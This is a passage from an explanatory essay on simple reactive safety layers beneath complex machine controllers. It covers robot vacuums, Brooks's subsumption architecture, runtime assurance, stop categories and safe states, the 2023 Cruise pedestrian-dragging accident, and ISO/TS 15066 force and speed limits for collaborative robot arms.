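# Simple reactive safety layers beneath complex controllers

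## What a reactive safety layer is and where the pattern came from

A reactive safety layer is a simple mechanism that can stop, replace or change a more complex controller's commands to keep the system within a stated limit. It sits between the controller and the motors, brakes or control surfaces, and uses a few measurements, such as distance, speed or height. It has no plan and no model of the task. It lets commands through unless a measurement comes too close to the limit.

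A robot vacuum cleaner has a cheap reactive safety layer. Its cleaning program drives it around the room in spirals and straight lines. Switches behind the front bumper detect collisions, and infrared sensors underneath detect the floor. When the bumper hits a chair leg, the robot backs off or turns away. When a sensor stops detecting the floor at the top of a staircase, the robot stops or turns from the edge. It responds this way whatever the cleaning program is commanding, even if the program has a bug.

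The cleaning program is the *primary controller*, which normally runs the robot. The *trigger* is the measured condition at which the safety layer acts, such as a closed switch or a missing reflection. The *fallback controller* then drives the wheels, here with a short routine that turns the robot until it detects the floor again. The *safe state* is the condition to which the layer brings the machine. For a vacuum cleaner, this is standing still on a flat floor, one of the easiest safe states to reach.

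The primary controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the jets had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A predicted collision with the ground triggered the system, and its fallback controller had only this one manoeuvre. The trigger did not depend on why the aircraft was diving, so a distracted pilot or a faulty autopilot in the same dive would have set off the same recovery.

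### The constraint set and the safe set

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ideas that people conflate in ordinary speech. The *constraint set* contains every state x in which the stated limit holds at this moment, written as φ(x) ≥ 0 for some function φ. For a car heading straight at a wall, the state is a distance d and a speed v, and the limit is d ≥ 0. In their example, a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour satisfies this limit, even though nobody would call it safe.

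The *safe set* contains only the states from which the available braking or steering can keep the car within the limit from then on. If a car travelling at speed v can only brake, and brakes at a constant rate a, it needs v²/2a to stop, so the safe set is every state in which the distance to the wall, d, is at least v²/2a. At 8 metres per second squared, a reasonable braking rate for a good car on a dry road, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop. Two feet from the wall, the fastest it can travel and still stop in time is about 3 metres per second, or 7 miles per hour.

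The formal property behind this is forward invariance, which means that under a given control law, a system that starts inside the set stays inside it. Hobbs and colleagues stress that this property is defined only for the machine together with its controller. If worn brakes halve the deceleration a, the stopping distance doubles and the safe set shrinks, but the constraint set doesn't change because the wall has not moved. The largest safe set that any achievable control law could produce is called the viability kernel. A simple fallback controller often produces a smaller safe set.

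A trigger therefore has to fire before the state leaves the safe set. If it waits until the state reaches the edge of the constraint set, it fires too late. The vacuum cleaner's bumper switch closes only after the robot has hit something, but that is soon enough because a light, slow robot may touch a chair leg as long as it does not keep pushing. At a staircase, the trigger has to fire before the robot goes over the edge.

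The numbers for a real robot are in iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides*, part of the documentation for a programmable educational robot. The default top speed is 0.306 metres per second although the robot can reach 0.460, because at higher speeds it may fail to stop in time after it detects a cliff. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the higher figure needs about 2.3 times the room. If the wheels slow at 0.9 metres per second squared, the documented limit on commanded acceleration, that means 12 centimetres in place of 5. (A cliff stop may well be harsher than that.)

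Reversing needs a different rule because the robot has cliff sensors only at the front. By default, it may back up only briefly, and only after driving forward has let it check the floor now behind it. If somebody picks it up and puts it down elsewhere, the limit on reversing applies at once. Together, a speed cap and a short memory keep the robot able to avoid the stairs.

### Brooks's layers, and which one overrides which

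Machines that stop themselves are much older than robots. On a train with an automatic air brake, pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. Engineers call such a device fail-safe, because the failure itself leads to the safe state. Anyone standing near a factory machine can press its emergency stop button, which stops the dangerous motion regardless of what the machine's program is doing. After either device has stopped a machine, somebody has to reset the device before the machine can run again.

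Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted mobile robots that could run for weeks without human help. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed a new way to organise their control. Most robots of the time used a chain of stages from sensing through mapping and planning to motor control, and the robot could not move until every stage worked. Brooks instead divided the problem into levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders about, at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable, and at level 3 it builds maps. The levels continue up to level 7, where the robot reasons about how objects in the world behave. His rule was to build level 0 first, debug it thoroughly and never alter it again. By 1986 he had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

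In Level 0, twelve sonar sensors feed a module that maps nearby obstacles. A module named Collide checks for anything dead ahead and, if it finds something, sends a halt signal that stops forward motion. Another module treats each obstacle as a repulsive force and adds up the forces, and a module named Runaway turns the robot away when the sum becomes significant. With only this level running, the robot found an open space and stayed there until somebody approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. Brooks (1985), an earlier memo with the same title, had shown the design only in simulation. The physical robot ran for some hours without a collision. This is weak evidence of safety, and Brooks adds that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly".

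In this scheme, which Brooks called the subsumption architecture, higher layers can override lower ones. A higher module can be wired to the input of a lower one, where each message it sends replaces the usual input for a fixed time. Brooks called this suppression. For example, the level 1 module Avoid combines the repulsive force that Runaway uses with a desired heading, and sends the result to the turning module in place of Runaway's command. Runaway keeps computing, but its commands don't reach the turning module as long as Avoid keeps sending.

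This made sense for Brooks's purpose. Avoid plans a little ahead and steers clear of collisions that Runaway would otherwise have to handle at the last moment, so Avoid should take priority. If a higher layer crashes or runs late, its messages stop and level 0 drives the robot again. But the arrangement offers much less protection when an upper layer sends wrong commands on time, which is the case people build safety layers for.

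Collide's halt signal is a partial exception. Brooks describes no wire that suppresses it, so an object dead ahead could still stop the robot with every upper layer running. That signal works like a modern safety layer, but only because no existing layer suppressed it. The architecture would have allowed a later layer to do so.

Later safety layers kept much of this design. They have a small, simple lower part that engineers finish and test first, that has its own connection from sensors to motors, and that runs all the time whether or not anything above it works. But they reversed the priority, so when the simple part and the complex part conflict over a limit, the simple part's command reaches the motors.

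### The Roomba's arbiter

The reversal is easy to see in the Roomba, which traces directly back to Brooks. He founded iRobot in 1990 with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle. Joe Jones, the Roomba's principal inventor, worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and later at iRobot, according to the Charles River Museum's *Joe Jones*. The robot went on sale in September 2002.

Jones (2020), in *Don't Fear the Robot*, explains the robot's control program with two behaviours. Cruise ignores every sensor and constantly commands the motors to drive forward. Escape reads the bumper. It commands a spin to the right if the left switch closes, a spin to the left if the right switch closes, and nothing if neither is closed. When both behaviours send a command, code called the arbiter passes on the one with the higher priority, which is Escape's. Robot hobbyists use the same scheme. DPRG's *Subsumption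 for the SR04 and jBot Robots* describes a version in which the winning task controls the motors for 50 milliseconds at a time. It still calls the overridden tasks "subsumed", Brooks's word, although the kind of task given top priority has changed.

The full product had more than two behaviours, all running on a microcontroller with 256 bytes of working memory. In its patent, *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, Jones and Mass rank escape behaviours above those that cover the floor. The cliff response immediately overrides all other behaviours and rotates the robot until the sensor no longer detects the drop. If the cliff reading lasts beyond a set time, the robot may shut off. If a wheel drops, the robot briefly drives its wheels backward, which helps clear false readings, then stops them. It resumes work if the wheel is back up within two seconds.

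The bump response both protects the robot and helps it navigate. In the patent's room-cleaning mode, the robot drives until it hits something and then picks a partly random new heading. The cliff and wheel-drop responses are closer to pure protection. They run on the same processor as the cleaning code, though, so a processor failure would disable them along with the cleaning, which is presumably acceptable in a vacuum cleaner.

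The boundary between the layers is clearer when an outsider writes the primary controller. The interface specification for iRobot's Create 2 robot (iRobot, 2015) describes a Safe mode in which an outside program has full control until the robot detects a cliff, a dropped wheel or a powered charger. Then all motors stop, and the robot reverts to a mode in which the program can read sensors but cannot drive. For the later Create 3, iRobot's *Reflexes* page uses "reflex" for reactive behaviours that temporarily override any user command, such as moving away from an obstacle until the bumper clears. iRobot's *Moving the Robot* describes a timeout as well. The robot follows the last velocity command for a fixed period and then stops unless a new one arrives, so it stops if a laptop drops its connection, much as a train brakes when it loses brake pressure.

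Both robots also let the user turn the protection off. On the Create 2, a one-byte command described in the manual does this, and the program that Safe mode is supposed to restrain can send it. This is a *bypass*, a route that lets the primary controller act without going through the safety layer.

### From priorities to runtime assurance

A priority list determines which command wins, but it doesn't ensure that the command comes early enough or that the fallback behaviour can handle the state it inherits. These questions matter more for an aircraft than for a vacuum cleaner, and answering them requires an argument about the safe set. From the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha worked on Simplex, an architecture that pairs a simple controller that engineers can verify with a more complex one that they cannot, and switches between them. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*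 (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the simple controller's safety while gaining the complex one's features.

Engineers now call the wider practice *runtime assurance*, which means checking a controller while it runs and overruling it when necessary. Hobbs and colleagues describe a primary controller that proposes a command u_des and a mechanism that uses u_des and the current state x to compute the actual command u_act. The actual command must respect the limits and should otherwise stay as close to u_des as possible. Some mechanisms switch outright to a fallback controller. Others, called *safety filters*, change the command as little as they can.

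Much of the current interest comes from learned controllers, such as neural networks, which are often too complex to be rigorously proven safe. Testing alone cannot establish their safety either. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need more than a century to log that many hours, and testing would have to start again each time the network was retrained.

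A safety layer offers a way around this, because its correctness need not depend on how the primary controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the layer gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when the primary controller changes. A manufacturer could replace its planner every week and keep the same verified brake.

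They also caution that their guarantees hold for a mathematical model of the machine and lapse when the real machine departs from it significantly. They want runtime assurance to add to people's confidence in a system, not to substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller. Everything described above also depends on a limit that somebody can state and a sensor can measure. The edge of a staircase is such a limit, but no sensor exists for many other things that people would like a capable machine not to do. Anyone who has to build or judge such a layer therefore needs to ask how far a small, checkable part can bound a more capable system above it.

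## Choosing the state to fall back to

The designer of a safety layer first has to decide which state is safe for the particular machine, and for how long. A robot vacuum cleaner can stand still on a flat floor indefinitely. Stopping is harder for most machines, for example because they are holding up a load, need to balance, or have traffic coming up behind. A drone hovering over a field is safe until its battery runs down. If that takes twenty minutes and a pilot can take over within five, hovering is a reasonable safe state.

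### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories by whether and when the motors lose power. In a category 0 stop, which Schneider Electric calls "an uncontrolled stop", the machine cuts power to its motors at once, and the moving parts coast or are slowed by a mechanical brake. In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered until they have brought the machine to rest, and then the power is cut. A category 2 stop also brakes under power but leaves the power on afterwards, so the motors can hold the machine in position.

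Category 0 needs the fewest working parts, but the machine keeps moving after the power is cut, and a heavy saw blade can coast for a long time. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep everybody out of the machine's reach until it stops. Category 1 can shorten that period, but only if the braking drive still works, and the same page cautions that this controlled braking "is not safety-relevant". A sensible design therefore cuts the power after a fixed time, whether or not the machine has stopped.

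A second standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* explains that one person must be able to trigger it by hand. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* also lists requirements from the 2006 edition, including a red actuator on a yellow background where practicable and protection against accidental operation. If the actuator is a long pull-rope, somebody must inspect the rope before resetting it. ISO 13850 also requires the emergency stop to override every other function, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The standard permits only stop categories 0 and 1, so the machine always ends without drive power.

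An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* therefore describes it as a "complementary protective measure", a backup that cannot replace guards or an automatic trigger.

### An arm, a gripper and a humanoid

For a robot arm bolted to the floor, the usual safe state is standing still with the power off. Most industrial arms have spring-loaded joint brakes that clamp when the power fails, so the arm doesn't sag. The installer can often choose how the arm stops. For example, the safety inputs on the IRC5, an industrial arm controller, can trigger either a category 0 or a category 1 stop, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*. The new hazard is that an arm with locked joints may keep somebody pinned against a wall, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand.

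If the arm is holding an engine block overhead, cutting all the power may make it drop the block. The safe state is a motionless arm with a closed gripper, and the gripper has to stay closed without help from the control program. A spring can do this, or a valve that traps the air in a pneumatic gripper. But a gripper that stays closed will also keep hold of a hand caught in it. The designer has to compare the two hazards for the specific job, and a gripper that handles foam cushions may reasonably open when it loses power.

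A humanoid robot that balances on two legs falls over when it loses power. If a rigid pole of length L topples from upright, its top hits the floor at a speed of √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 16 miles per hour. A real robot folds at the knees and hips, so this is only a rough guide. If the emergency stop button is on the robot's body, whoever presses it is standing where the robot may land.

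The best option is probably a category 1 stop in which the robot kneels or sits before the power goes off. This needs clear floor, working leg motors and a balance program that keeps working for another second or two. Standing still with the power on, as in category 2, is quicker, but the robot stays upright only while its balance program keeps running. If that program has failed, neither option works, and the remaining precaution is to keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

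No published ISO standard yet specifies which state a factory humanoid should fall back to. According to a copy of the proposal for a new standard from BSI, the British standards body, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover factories. ISO approved work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. By February 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aiming to publish in about May 2028, according to *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (ZDNet Korea, 2026). Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference in Seoul that the standard has to address falls after a loss of power.

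ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not cover homes or robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control. The text had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, so its contents can still change.

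Manufacturers are not waiting for it. China alone produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (Global Times, 2026). Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* reports that the country has also released a national standard system for humanoids, which includes a part on safety and ethics. But a company that sells a factory humanoid before 2028 will largely have to choose and defend the robot's safe state itself.

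### Aircraft and cars

An aeroplane's wings need airspeed, so its safe state has to be a kind of motion, such as a climb with level wings or a circle at constant height. The F-16's collision avoidance system used the climb. An aircraft circling at 100 metres per second in a 30-degree bank traces a circle about 3.5 kilometres across, and could hit hills or other aircraft in that space. The safe state also lasts only as long as the fuel, so a pilot or an automatic system still has to land the aircraft.

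Choosing a fallback state for a car is harder than it looks, even though a car can stop almost anywhere. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state in which an automated car should end up when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name overstates the requirement. The term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest level available. J3016 also excludes safety from its scope.

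A car that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind, a risk that the robotaxi company Cruise acknowledged for unexpected braking in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. It may also block an ambulance, and stranded robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism in San Francisco by 2023. Pulling over avoids much of this, but the car has to move to do so, which requires working sensors and a correct map.

The self-driving car company Cruise ranked its fallbacks by how much of the car still worked. With a moderate fault, the car could pull over. If it lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system slowed it gradually and steered it away from places such as intersections. If it lost the whole main system, it stopped quickly in its own lane. This ranking makes sense for faults inside the car, but it helps less after a collision, when the car may work perfectly and a person may be trapped underneath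 it.

### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) filed an investigation of the accident with California's utilities regulator. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise commissioned both, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favourably as possible, but the facts in them are still damaging.

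At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After both drove off on green, a pedestrian entered the far crosswalk against her signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 miles per hour without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

She landed about 21 feet in front of the car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at 19.1 miles per hour, and hit her at 18.6. Exponent calculated that to miss her completely, the car would have had to brake the instant she landed. Koopman argues that the car had earlier warning, because its cameras had captured the Nissan hitting her more than two seconds before that.

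The left front wheel ran over her, and 1.78 seconds after impact the car stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started a pull-over manoeuvre. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet before its final stop, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The software that chose this manoeuvre had several facts wrong. Its choice depended partly on the location of the impact, which it inferred from the objects it had been tracking just before. The pedestrian was lying so low and so close that the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but instead it looked for a stopping place in the outermost lane.

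The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the place where the car was standing. The software also didn't track the woman beneath the car. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

According to Exponent, the car's failure to recognise her consistently as a pedestrian did not affect its response. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible person. This was a cautious default for what the car had hit, but the designers also needed one for where that person or object was, such as staying still whenever the location was in doubt.

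A much cruder measurement, of wheel rotation, ended the manoeuvre. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others. The car's fault monitoring registered this as a degraded state and stopped the car without detecting that a person was there. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

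Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging when they briefed state and federal regulators the next day, and California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car would have stayed where it was if it had had the updated software. The company estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of at least one such collision in the roughly five million miles Cruise had driven is between 5 and 40 percent. The accident is consistent with the estimate, but a single event is only weak evidence for it.

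Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged a design that moved too readily. He recommends that after any detected collision the car wait briefly for remote staff, even if it blocks the road. That seems right to me, because a minute of blocked traffic does very little harm compared with what happened in those seven seconds.

### Four questions about a proposed safe state

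1. Can the machine reach it from every state in which it operates? A humanoid halfway up a staircase with a box in its arms may have nowhere to kneel. Its designer then has to find another safe state or keep it off the stairs. The route matters as well as the destination, since at Chernobyl the shutdown rods at first increased the reactor's power as they went in.

2. Will it stay there without the primary controller? A car with its parking brake on will. A hovering drone needs a separate stabilising controller, and enough battery to outlast the longest likely wait for help.

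3. Is it harmless to bystanders, including anyone the sensors cannot detect? The designer has to ask this about staying still as well as about moving. When the Cruise car finally stopped, one of its tyres was on the pedestrian's leg.

4. Can the machine leave it again, and who decides when? Firefighters need a way to move a stopped car, or to keep it where it is. In San Francisco, emergency responders used the car's own voice link to ask the remote staff not to move it while they freed her. Before a car moves off by itself after a collision, it should have positive evidence that nobody is beneath it. An empty list of detected pedestrians is not enough.

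## Limiting force and speed before adding a protective layer

Before choosing a sensor or a trigger, a designer should check whether the machine needs to be dangerous. If a robot arm is too light and slow to hurt anybody, it stays harmless even with broken sensors and a faulty program. Engineers call this *inherently safe design*, which means removing or reducing a hazard so that safety doesn't depend on sensors or software.

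The idea of limiting a hazard before adding protection owes much to the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant near Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Kletz's 1978 article on the lessons of the explosion was called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". A plant that holds one tonne of flammable liquid cannot release fifty tonnes, even if valves fail or operators make mistakes. In a moving machine, mass, speed and motor force correspond to the stored liquid.

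The draft second edition of ISO 12100, ISO's general machine safety standard, puts protective measures in a fixed order (ISO, 2025). The designer first makes the machine less dangerous, for example by limiting the mass or speed of its moving parts, or by making a gap too narrow for a finger. Guards and protective devices come next, for hazards that the design could not reasonably remove. Warnings and instructions come last and cannot replace the other measures. A reactive safety layer is a protective device, so it belongs in the second step.

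Limiting force and speed comes first because, according to the draft, measures built into the machine are likely to stay effective, whereas even good safeguards can fail or be defeated, and people may not follow instructions. Workers have a motive to defeat a safeguard that slows production, but they can't switch off an arm's low weight. Safe design is also the only step that can eliminate a hazard rather than leave it in place behind a guard.

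### How fast a robot arm may touch somebody

Some robot arms work next to people without a fence, so contact is always possible. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets a maximum force for each region of the body and gives a formula for converting that force into a speed limit.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the force limits largely to a project at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed slowly on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which comes well before injury. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force.

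The formula treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot, with effective mass m_R, moves at speed v towards a body part of effective mass m_H, which is at rest. The spring, of stiffness k, represents the flesh. It compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. Because momentum is conserved, the kinetic energy lost by then is ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R. All of it has gone into the spring, and a spring pushing with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the permitted speed:

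v = F/√(μk)

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reprint the specification's values. With a robot of 10 kilograms effective mass, they give these speeds for slow or lasting contact:

| Contact | Force limit F | Stiffness k | Body mass m_H | Combined mass μ | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
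| Free hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.57 kg | 0.68 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 8 kg | 0.31 m/s |
| Hand pinned against a table | 140 N | 75 N/mm | cannot recoil | 10 kg | 0.16 m/s |

The robot has to move more slowly near the chest than near the hand, even though the force limit is the same and the chest, being three times softer, can absorb three times as much energy before it hurts. The arm knocks a light hand out of the way, but the chest has 40 kilograms behind it and barely moves, so far more of the arm's energy goes into squeezing it. For a brief contact, doubling the force limit doubles both speeds, to 1.36 metres per second near the hand and 0.63 near the chest.

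A hand pinned against a surface can't move away from the robot arm. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's formula does not explicitly cover this case, and they recommend treating the pinned body part as infinitely heavy, which lowers the permitted speed to about a quarter of that for a free hand. The designer also can't rely on the allowance for brief contact, because the arm may keep pressing. A nearby table edge that could pin a hand can therefore matter more than whether the arm hits a hand or the chest.

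The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. The specification estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the full mass of the load, so an arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load counts as 10 kilograms. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this rule was often too cautious, but they add that in some postures the arm's effective mass is higher than the estimate, so the calculated speed is too high.

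These limits are now part of a full international standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers industrial robot installations. ISO copied the methods unchanged into Annex M, and ISO (2025) lists biomechanical limits among the things to verify and validate. The revised standard applies the term "collaborative" only to applications, not to robots, because the same arm may hold a sponge in one application and a knife in another. IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm, reports that the companion standard for the robots themselves, ISO 10218-1:2025, also creates a class of very weak robots with reduced requirements for their control systems. A manufacturer that makes its arm weak enough can therefore use a simpler safety layer.

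### What crash tests found

The contact model predicts pain, but Sami Haddadin and his colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) wanted to know when a robot would injure somebody, so they took one to a car crash-test centre. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes how they drove a 14-kilogram arm into a standard crash-test dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The German automobile club ADAC calculated the injury scores for the head, neck and chest, and all of them fell in the lowest quarter of the best band of the European car safety rating.

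The researchers then let the arm hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 on the head. They observed no injury. A test on one volunteer is weak evidence about children or frail people, and DLR had developed the arm itself. Still, the head impacts reached speeds far above the contact model's limit for the skull, which would be only about 0.23 metres per second for an arm with the effective mass used in the dummy tests, about 4 kilograms.

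Their result on timing matters most for safety layers. In a hard impact with the dummy's head, the force peak lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the torque in the arm's joints rose when the peak was practically over. The researchers also tried an almost ideal trigger, with an accelerometer at the point of impact and an arm that switched control mode within a millisecond. The injury scores stayed the same because the motors could not take energy out of the arm fast enough. Once such an impact has begun, the arm cannot react in time to soften it, so the severity depends on the arm's mass, its speed before contact, and any padding.

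In tests of industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms against a simplified dummy head, the two heavier robots produced similar head injury scores at the same speed, despite the tenfold difference in their weight. Being hit by a huge robot at 2 metres per second is much like running into a wall at that speed. In the researchers' model, an effective mass of 17 kilograms produces 90 percent of the greatest possible force on a head. Halving the mass of a very heavy arm therefore barely reduces the force in a free collision, but halving its speed halves the force.

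This holds only if the head can move. In simulations of a robot hitting a pinned head at 2 metres per second, the force on the forehead was 3.5 kilonewtons with the light arm and 86.3 kilonewtons with the heaviest robot. Even the light arm broke the upper jaw at that speed, though not at 1 metre per second. A 2004 United Auto Workers report cited by Haddadin and colleagues indicates that most robot injuries involve a clamped body part.

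An active layer does help against slow squeezing. A nearly straight arm can push very hard even with weak motors, just as a person can brace a door with a locked elbow. The researchers calculated that a slow, rigid arm could break a pinned upper jaw over about the last 27 centimetres before it was fully straight. If the arm stopped instantly on detecting a tenth of its maximum joint torque, that distance shrank to about 2 centimetres.

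### Springs, small motors, end stops and governors

A *compliant actuator* has a spring between the motor and the part of the arm it moves. Without the spring, even a small motor can make an arm hit hard, because a gearbox that multiplies torque by 100 multiplies the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by 10,000. The spring gives way during an impact, so a person hit by the arm feels mainly the inertia of the part beyond the spring.

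Softer joints, which robot designers hoped would make arms safer, did not reduce head injury in simulations by Haddadin and colleagues. The head injury score was 28.8 at all three joint stiffnesses they tried. They found that the modest flexibility their arm already had, from its gears and torque sensors, was enough. Softer joints may still reduce the force on softer body parts, such as an arm, and they protect the robot's gears. But a spring can also store energy and release it, moving the arm faster than its motor could, so a very springy arm may be more dangerous at full speed than a stiffer one.

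Soft padding works better against hard knocks because it spreads the impact over more time. It can also give an active layer time to react. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports tests of a padded skin that detects contact. With the skin wired to the emergency stop, an arm could move at 0.45 metres per second in a pinned contact, compared with 0.13 under the specification alone. The force limits were 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 newtons after that.

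Small motors limit how hard an arm can squeeze, except near the straight position. They do much less to limit the force of a fast impact, because the moving arm already carries the energy. A slip clutch also limits force, by slipping above a set torque. The 54-kilogram robot in the crash tests had a related device, a flange that broke away when the tool met too much force. Only the flange and the attached test piece, which together weighed 1.4 kilograms, took part in the impact, and the robot scored lower than the much lighter DLR arm.

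A mechanical end stop is a solid block that a joint cannot pass. It can keep an arm out of a walkway or keep its elbow from straightening. It has to be strong enough to stop the arm at full speed with the heaviest load.

On old steam engines, a speed governor used spinning weights that swung outwards as the engine sped up and closed the steam valve. The governor had no software, but it was still a reactive safety layer because its parts had to move in time. An electric motor has a speed limit that needs no such reaction. As the motor turns, it generates a voltage that opposes its supply, and it cannot drive itself beyond the speed at which the two balance. Lowering the supply voltage therefore lowers that limit, although gravity can still pull a falling arm faster.

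### What the limits cost and how they fail

| Measure | Main cost | Typical failure | Can a software update change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light arm | Payload and stiffness | Somebody mounts a heavier tool | No |
| Small motor or slip clutch | Lifting force and acceleration | The clutch seizes, or somebody overtightens it | No |
| End stop | Reach | A bolt shears, or somebody removes the block | No |
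| Padding | Bulk | The padding tears or hardens | No |
| Speed cap in software | Speed | Somebody enters a wrong value | Yes |
| Contact detection | Interruptions from false activations | A sensor fails, or the stop comes too late | Yes |

Physical limits restrict a robot all the time, even when the room is empty. An active layer can let a strong arm run at full speed until somebody approaches, which is why factories accept its extra parts and failures. A very weak arm could not lift a heavy load, and a stronger arm has to move more slowly near people when it carries one. If the 10-kilogram robot in the example picks up another 10 kilograms, its permitted speed near a chest falls from 0.31 to 0.24 metres per second.

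It isn't always obvious which kind of limit a robot has. An arm sold as force-limited may have powerful motors and a program that stops them when the measured torque gets too high. That program is an active layer, and so is a speed cap calculated with the contact formula and stored as a setting. A buyer should ask how fast and how hard the arm could move if every software limit were set wrongly. The same question applies when a line of code replaces a hardware interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action until some condition is met.

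Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes an arm respond to contact as if it were lighter, so that the formula permits a higher speed. In simulation, their arms moved faster while staying within the limits. But the DLR tests give reason to doubt that this would work in a hard impact, because the force may peak before the controller can respond. Impact measurements would have to show that the arm hits more softly before anyone relied on the higher speed.

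### Sharp tools, hot loads and vehicles

A force limit does not protect against a sharp tool, because the tool concentrates the force on a tiny area. Zanella and colleagues explain that the tabulated forces assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre, and that for a fixed pressure limit the permitted speed is proportional to the area. If a blade touches the chest over one square millimetre, the permitted speed in the example falls from 0.31 metres per second to about 3 millimetres per second, so the arm would need more than five minutes to travel one metre. A retractable sheath or a fence around the blade is more practical.

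Slowing a robot arm that carries a ladle of molten metal does little to reduce the burn hazard, because the metal burns anyone who touches it at any speed. Carrying less metal at a time makes a spill smaller, but foundry work needs hot metal, so people have to stay away from it. Similarly, using small motors doesn't reduce the energy of a falling humanoid robot, because that energy comes from gravity.

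Road vehicles have to be heavy and fast to be useful. For a very heavy machine, the contact formula limits speed to about 0.14 metres per second against a chest, or half a kilometre per hour. Allowing for brief contact raises this limit to one kilometre per hour. Manufacturers can reduce injuries by lowering a vehicle's top speed and softening its front. But contact with a car in ordinary traffic cannot be made safe, so the car has to detect pedestrians and brake early enough to stop before reaching them.

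## Deciding what the layer senses and how early it must act

If contact with a machine cannot be made harmless, its designer has to choose a sensor, calculate the distance at which it must detect a person, and decide what the machine should do if the sensor fails.

### What each sensor measures and how it fails

If the infrared lamp in a robot vacuum's cliff sensor burns out, the reflection from the floor disappears and the robot stops as it would at a staircase, without any extra circuit. A radar sensor sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. If its receiver fails, it measures no echoes, just as it would on an empty road, so the machine keeps going. A radar therefore has to test itself continually.

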